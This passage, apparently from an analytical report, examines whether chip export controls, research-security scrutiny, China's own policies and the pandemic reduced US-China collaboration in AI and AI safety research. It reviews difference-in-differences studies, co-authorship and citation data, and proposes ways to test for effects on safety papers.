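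China has added restrictions of its own, including the travel approvals described earlier. On 16 October 2026 it proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the draft exempts technology already public through papers or open-source releases. Concordia AI's newsletter calls the controls "not the end of open weight". Citations and downloads could therefore continue much as before, but joint projects are at greater risk from the controls because co-authors share methods for months before they publish.

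Chinese policy had already changed in less visible ways. The five-year plan for 2016–2020 had a separate programme for international cooperation in science, but the next two did not. The Quincy Institute, an American think tank, warns against concluding from this that cooperation no longer matters to Beijing. In March 2020 the government also stopped encouraging academics to publish in international journals, which could reduce the number of Chinese papers that Western databases record.

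There were also some steps toward cooperation. The two governments held talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024, and that November their leaders agreed that people would keep control of any decision to use nuclear weapons. Concordia AI reported the launch of a new AI dialogue in May 2026, and Trump and Xi agreed on talks when they met that September. It is too early to look for an effect of the September agreement in published papers.

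### Ruling out other causes

To attribute a decline to one of these measures, an analyst has to estimate what would have happened without it. The usual method is difference-in-differences, which compares a group that the measure affected with a similar group that it did not:

effect = (affected group after − affected group before) − (comparison group after − comparison group before)

Suppose 10% of American safety papers had a Chinese co-author before a measure and 8% afterwards, while the share with a British co-author went from 6% to 5.5%. The Chinese share fell by 2 points and the British share by half a point, so the estimated effect is a fall of 1.5 points. This estimate is right only if the two shares would have moved in parallel without the measure. Analysts can't observe that directly, but they can check whether the shares moved in parallel beforehand.

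Britain is an imperfect comparison because its research community has not grown on the scale of China's. As good partners become easier to find in China, researchers there have less need to work with Americans.

The pandemic also makes the effect of rivalry harder to isolate. China kept its borders largely closed until January 2023, longer than Britain or the United States did. Projects that would have started during visits in 2020 or 2021 might have produced papers in 2022 or 2023, so the absence of those papers could look like an effect of the chip controls. A 2020–2022 baseline could instead hide a decline, because joint work may already have been unusually low in those years. Analysts should report results against both pre-pandemic and pandemic baselines.

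Company secrecy can also reduce joint papers, because an American lab that stops publishing its research also stops publishing any work with Chinese co-authors. Repeating the analysis with only university papers would show how much this matters.

### AI research as a whole

Some of the best-known figures end too early to show the effect of the chip controls. Joint US–China papers in all fields fell by 5% in 2021, according to Japanese government analysts, although international papers in general rose by 7%. ETO found that joint AI papers rose by about 3% that year. This suggests that collaboration held up better in AI than in other fields, despite AI's political importance. But the two figures come from different databases, and AI research was growing so fast that joint papers could have risen by 3% and still become a smaller share of all AI papers.

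Stanford's AI Index reported a similar rise of 2.1%, the smallest since 2010. *Horizontal and Longitudinal Comparisons Among AI Subfields* cites this as evidence that cooperation had contracted, although the figure shows slower growth. The international share of machine-learning papers also fell from 2020 to 2024, which the paper links to reduced work between China and the United States. Those years include both the chip controls and the pandemic, and without a comparison group the paper cannot separate their effects.

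Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026, *Science and Public Policy*) mapped collaboration in 1.4 million AI papers from 2000 to 2025 and divided those years into four phases. Collaboration peaked in 2017–2021, and "strategic bifurcation" followed in 2022–2025. They argue that political intervention and industrial strategy increasingly shape who works with whom.

The timing fits other explanations as well as rivalry, because ChatGPT's release, the reopening of China's borders and a surge in Chinese output all came in the same period as the chip controls. Two countries can also grow apart in a co-authorship network without writing fewer papers together, if each adds other partners faster. *New report shows China dominates in AI research* (Ellis, 2025) reports that China remained American AI researchers' strongest foreign partner in data for 2000–2024.

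Gallo and colleagues examined whether countries are forming blocs around the two powers. Their AI papers end in 2021, so they can't test the chip controls, but the shortfall in US–China work described earlier had been growing since about 2000. Other countries followed several paths:

| Change from 2000 to 2021 | Countries |
|---|---|
| Closer to the United States, further from China | Britain, Germany |
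| Closer to China, further from the United States | India, Poland, Singapore, South Korea, Taiwan |
| Closer to both | France, Italy, the Netherlands, Canada, Japan, Israel |

These groups don't match political alliances. South Korea and Poland, both American allies, moved towards China. Europe's most productive countries also moved apart from one another, which is hard to explain by political hostility.

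Evidence from outside AI also suggests that collaboration began to decline before 2022. Wu and colleagues found that American and Chinese researchers' preference for writing together, already close to zero or negative, had fallen further since 2015. The Strategist reports that joint research peaked in 2019 in the Australian Strategic Policy Institute's data on 74 technologies. That timing fits the scrutiny of researchers better than the chip controls, though the pandemic, which began soon afterwards, may also have contributed.

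### Effects on scientists with ties to the other country

Several studies have used difference-in-differences to estimate how American policy and the wider tensions affected scientists. Besides the work of Jia and Flynn and their colleagues, they include *Scientific Isolation?* (Aghion, Antonin and colleagues, 2025) and *Pivoting as an Adaptive Strategy to Geopolitical Tensions in U.S. Science* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026).

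| Study | Affected group | Comparison group | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jia and colleagues | US life scientists with past co-authors in China | US life scientists with other foreign co-authors | 2.1% fewer papers, 10.1% fewer citations |
| Li and colleagues | US scientists with at least three papers with Chinese co-authors | similar US scientists with other foreign co-authors | 17.5% less federal funding |
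| Aghion and colleagues | Chinese researchers with American but no European co-authors | Chinese researchers with European but no American co-authors | 6% fewer citations, about 9% fewer papers in top journals |
| Flynn and colleagues | Chinese teams' references to American papers | the same teams' references to British papers | 6.5% smaller share of references |

All four studies place the start of the change between 2016 and 2019, so none of them estimates the effect of the chip controls.

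Jia and colleagues compared 35,140 scientists who had collaborators in China with 78,086 who had collaborators in other countries. The pandemic disrupted both groups' foreign partnerships, but China's stricter rules could have hurt the first group more. This is less likely to explain the whole result because the decline started in 2019 and was larger in fields that relied more on NIH money and on joint work with China. Several of the 12 scientists the team interviewed had become less willing to start projects with Chinese partners.

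The study by Li and colleagues covers science and engineering more broadly and is more relevant to AI. By the end of 2021, 92% of the affected scientists were still publishing, compared with 95% of the others. Departures were more common in engineering, computing, mathematics and the physical sciences. Affected scientists also changed topics more often, which reduced the funding losses in less sensitive fields but not in riskier ones such as nanotechnology. The lower funding doesn't prove that agencies rejected these scientists more often, because some may have stopped applying.

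Aghion and colleagues come closer to measuring exchange than studies of lost funding or citations, which are evidence of harm to individual scientists. After 2018, the Chinese researchers they studied published markedly fewer papers with American co-authors, relative to the comparison group's papers with Europeans, and did not replace those co-authors with equally accomplished ones. The team roughly estimates that the lost partnerships reduced China's output of papers by about 4% overall and by around 20% in top journals. The effect may be somewhat overstated if Europeans who avoided neither side became more attractive partners, since that would have helped the comparison group.

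In a 2021 survey that Aghion and colleagues cite, 16% of scientists at leading American universities who had recently done research involving China said they had unexpectedly ended or suspended a collaboration. The most common reason was that they wanted to keep their distance from Chinese collaborators because of the China Initiative.

Flynn and colleagues measured citations in papers from 2011 to 2019. After 2016, the American share of Chinese teams' references fell by 1.4 percentage points relative to the British share. The fall was larger for recent, highly cited work, which researchers need to keep up with their field.

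Part of this result may arise because the method compares changes in percentage points, and the American share is much larger than the British one. The published figures imply that about 21% of the references went to American papers and 4% to British ones. If Chinese teams had cut both shares by 8% because there was more good Chinese work to cite, the American share would have fallen by 1.7 points and the British share by 0.3. The method would then show an effect of 1.4 points even though Chinese researchers had treated the two countries alike. However, the two shares moved in parallel before 2016, when Chinese research was already growing, which counts against this explanation. Comparing percentage changes as well would show how much of the result it accounts for.

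In the other direction, Flynn and colleagues found no significant change in how often Americans cited Chinese work. But only about 1.7% of the references in the American and British papers they studied were to Chinese work, and the estimate is too imprecise to rule out a fall of up to 9%. The study therefore doesn't show that Chinese researchers reacted more strongly than Americans did.

The same team found that ethnically Chinese students became 15% less likely to enter American doctoral programmes after 2016, and 4% less likely to take their first job in the United States if they graduated there. More of them went to other English-speaking countries. Fewer arrivals reduce joint research only after a delay, so a drop in student numbers in 2018 could lead to fewer joint papers in 2024. Someone who looked only at the 2024 figures might blame the chip controls.

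### Falling shares and rising numbers

*The Securitization of Science* (Wagner, 2026) gives totals for Chinese papers in all fields. Subtracting the purely domestic papers leaves those with foreign co-authors. These increased in number but shrank as a share of China's output, as in the 2018–2023 figures given earlier.

| | 2018 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| All Chinese papers | 604,000 | 1,310,000 |
| Domestic papers | 464,000 | 1,080,000 |
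| Papers with foreign co-authors | 140,000 | 230,000 |
| Share with foreign co-authors | 23% | 18% |

Wagner describes the growth in all Chinese papers as 54%, but the totals show that output more than doubled.

Wagner also found that international shares fell by only 3 to 6 points in computer science and engineering, which American policy treats as sensitive, but by 8 to 24 points in psychology, nursing and several other health fields. If research-security rules had driven the decline, the sensitive fields should have fallen most. Wagner concludes that researchers kept their most valuable partnerships despite the rules. The evidence is weaker for exchange with the United States, because the figures combine co-authors from every foreign country. A Chinese computer scientist who replaced an American partner with a British one would leave them unchanged.

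The Strategist uses a measure that allows for growth on both sides:

collaboration intensity = joint output / √(American output × Chinese output)

By this measure, the intensity of US–China collaboration is moving back towards its 2005 level. Even at that level, there would be far more joint research than in 2005. The number of papers in the data grew fivefold by 2024, and China's share rose from 13% to nearly 40%, so Chinese output grew about fifteenfold. If American output doubled, there would be more than five times as much joint research at the 2005 intensity.

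Intensity can also fall without anyone withdrawing. If Chinese output quadrupled while American output and the number of joint papers stayed the same, intensity would halve, even though Americans were working with Chinese colleagues as often as before. Reporting the American and Chinese shares separately makes this visible.

Researchers may also start avoiding sensitive words when they describe their work, in which case programs that classify papers by their titles and abstracts would miss some of it. Wagner compared about 9,000 computer science papers by authors in China with papers from around the world and found that some security-related words had become rarer in the Chinese sample. "Facial recognition" disappeared from that sample after 2018, but this probably reflects the sample's small size more than caution, because "face recognition", which means the same thing, declined by 31% there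 and 32% worldwide. Use of "adversarial", a common word in research on attacks against AI, rose about four times as fast in the Chinese sample as in the worldwide one.

### Borrowing after the chip controls

Researchers can use more of each other's work even as they write fewer papers together. Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues (2026) found in *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* that American and Chinese researchers mention Chinese open models in their papers at broadly similar rates. Company researchers in each country mention models from both, with a modest preference for their own country's. Chinese open models spread after the first chip controls, and researchers can use them without contacting their developers.

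Jin and colleagues go further and suggest that the controls encouraged Chinese developers to use open models. They counted how often people copied code repositories on GitHub, a website for sharing software, in the weeks around the three rounds of chip controls and the CHIPS Act of August 2022, which subsidised American chipmaking. Weekly copies per language-model repository rose by 0.143 in the group they associate with China and by 0.012 in the group they associate with the United States.

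However, they assigned copies to countries by time of day, counting those made before 18:00 as Chinese and later ones as American. If the times are in UTC, as in GitHub's public records, the Chinese group also includes the European working day and the morning in New York. The Chinese window is 18 hours long and the American one six, which would explain a threefold difference but not the twelvefold one they found.

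One of the four events, the December 2024 chip controls, came less than four weeks before DeepSeek released its V3 model on 26 December, and developers may have been responding to the model. Jin and colleagues used repositories unrelated to language models as a comparison, but this can't rule out an effect from V3 because a new language model would not affect those repositories in the same way.

Their evidence that Chinese researchers turned to methods that need less computing power has a simpler weakness. They subtracted the American count of papers using these methods from the Chinese count and tracked the difference after 2022. That difference would grow as Chinese output grew, even if these methods' share of Chinese research stayed the same. The share of each country's AI papers that use these methods would show whether researchers had shifted toward them.

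### What carries over to safety research

Almost all the safety-specific data come from before the period to be tested. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* charts the foreign co-authors of American safety researchers by country and year. China overtook Britain as their largest foreign partner in 2017 and kept that position, though most American safety papers had no foreign co-author. The chart omits 2023 and 2024 because the data were incomplete, so it provides a baseline but almost no evidence from after the first chip controls. The NeurIPS shares for 2024 and 2025 lack a baseline from before the controls, and they cover AI as a whole.

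In safety research too, exchanges between the two countries can fall as a share of output while rising in number, because Chinese safety output has grown much faster than American output. The finding that researchers in each country use the other's models without writing papers together also applies, because American safety researchers already build on Qwen and DeepSeek.

Researchers' caution probably extends to AI safety work at American universities, where professors may depend on federal grants and face the same questions about Chinese partners as colleagues in other fields. Staff at privately funded non-profits have less reason to worry about grants, though they may still worry about their reputation. Because much American safety work happens outside universities, the size of the effect in medical research is a poor guide to its size in safety. Safety papers also may not have followed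 the trend in AI as a whole in 2021, since joint work on a small and growing subject can depend on a few teams.

ETO's tables of joint safety papers would allow a first direct test once the later years are complete. An analyst could compare the number of American papers with Chinese co-authors before and after October 2022, use papers with British co-authors as the comparison, and repeat the calculation for universities alone. The sample may be too small to detect an effect of 6%, the size that Aghion and colleagues found for citations. If there were 170 joint US–China safety papers a year, chance could produce a difference of about 12% between two three-year periods, and the British comparison would add further uncertainty.

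Following individual researchers would help to separate the effect of caution from that of growth in the number of Chinese papers. An analyst could identify American safety researchers who had written with colleagues in China before October 2022, match them with researchers whose foreign partners were in Britain or Canada, and compare how many in each group kept working with those partners. That growth would not automatically change the result. The analyst should also interview some of those who stopped, because the publication record looks the same whether someone withdrew out of fear, a student graduated, or a company forbade publication.
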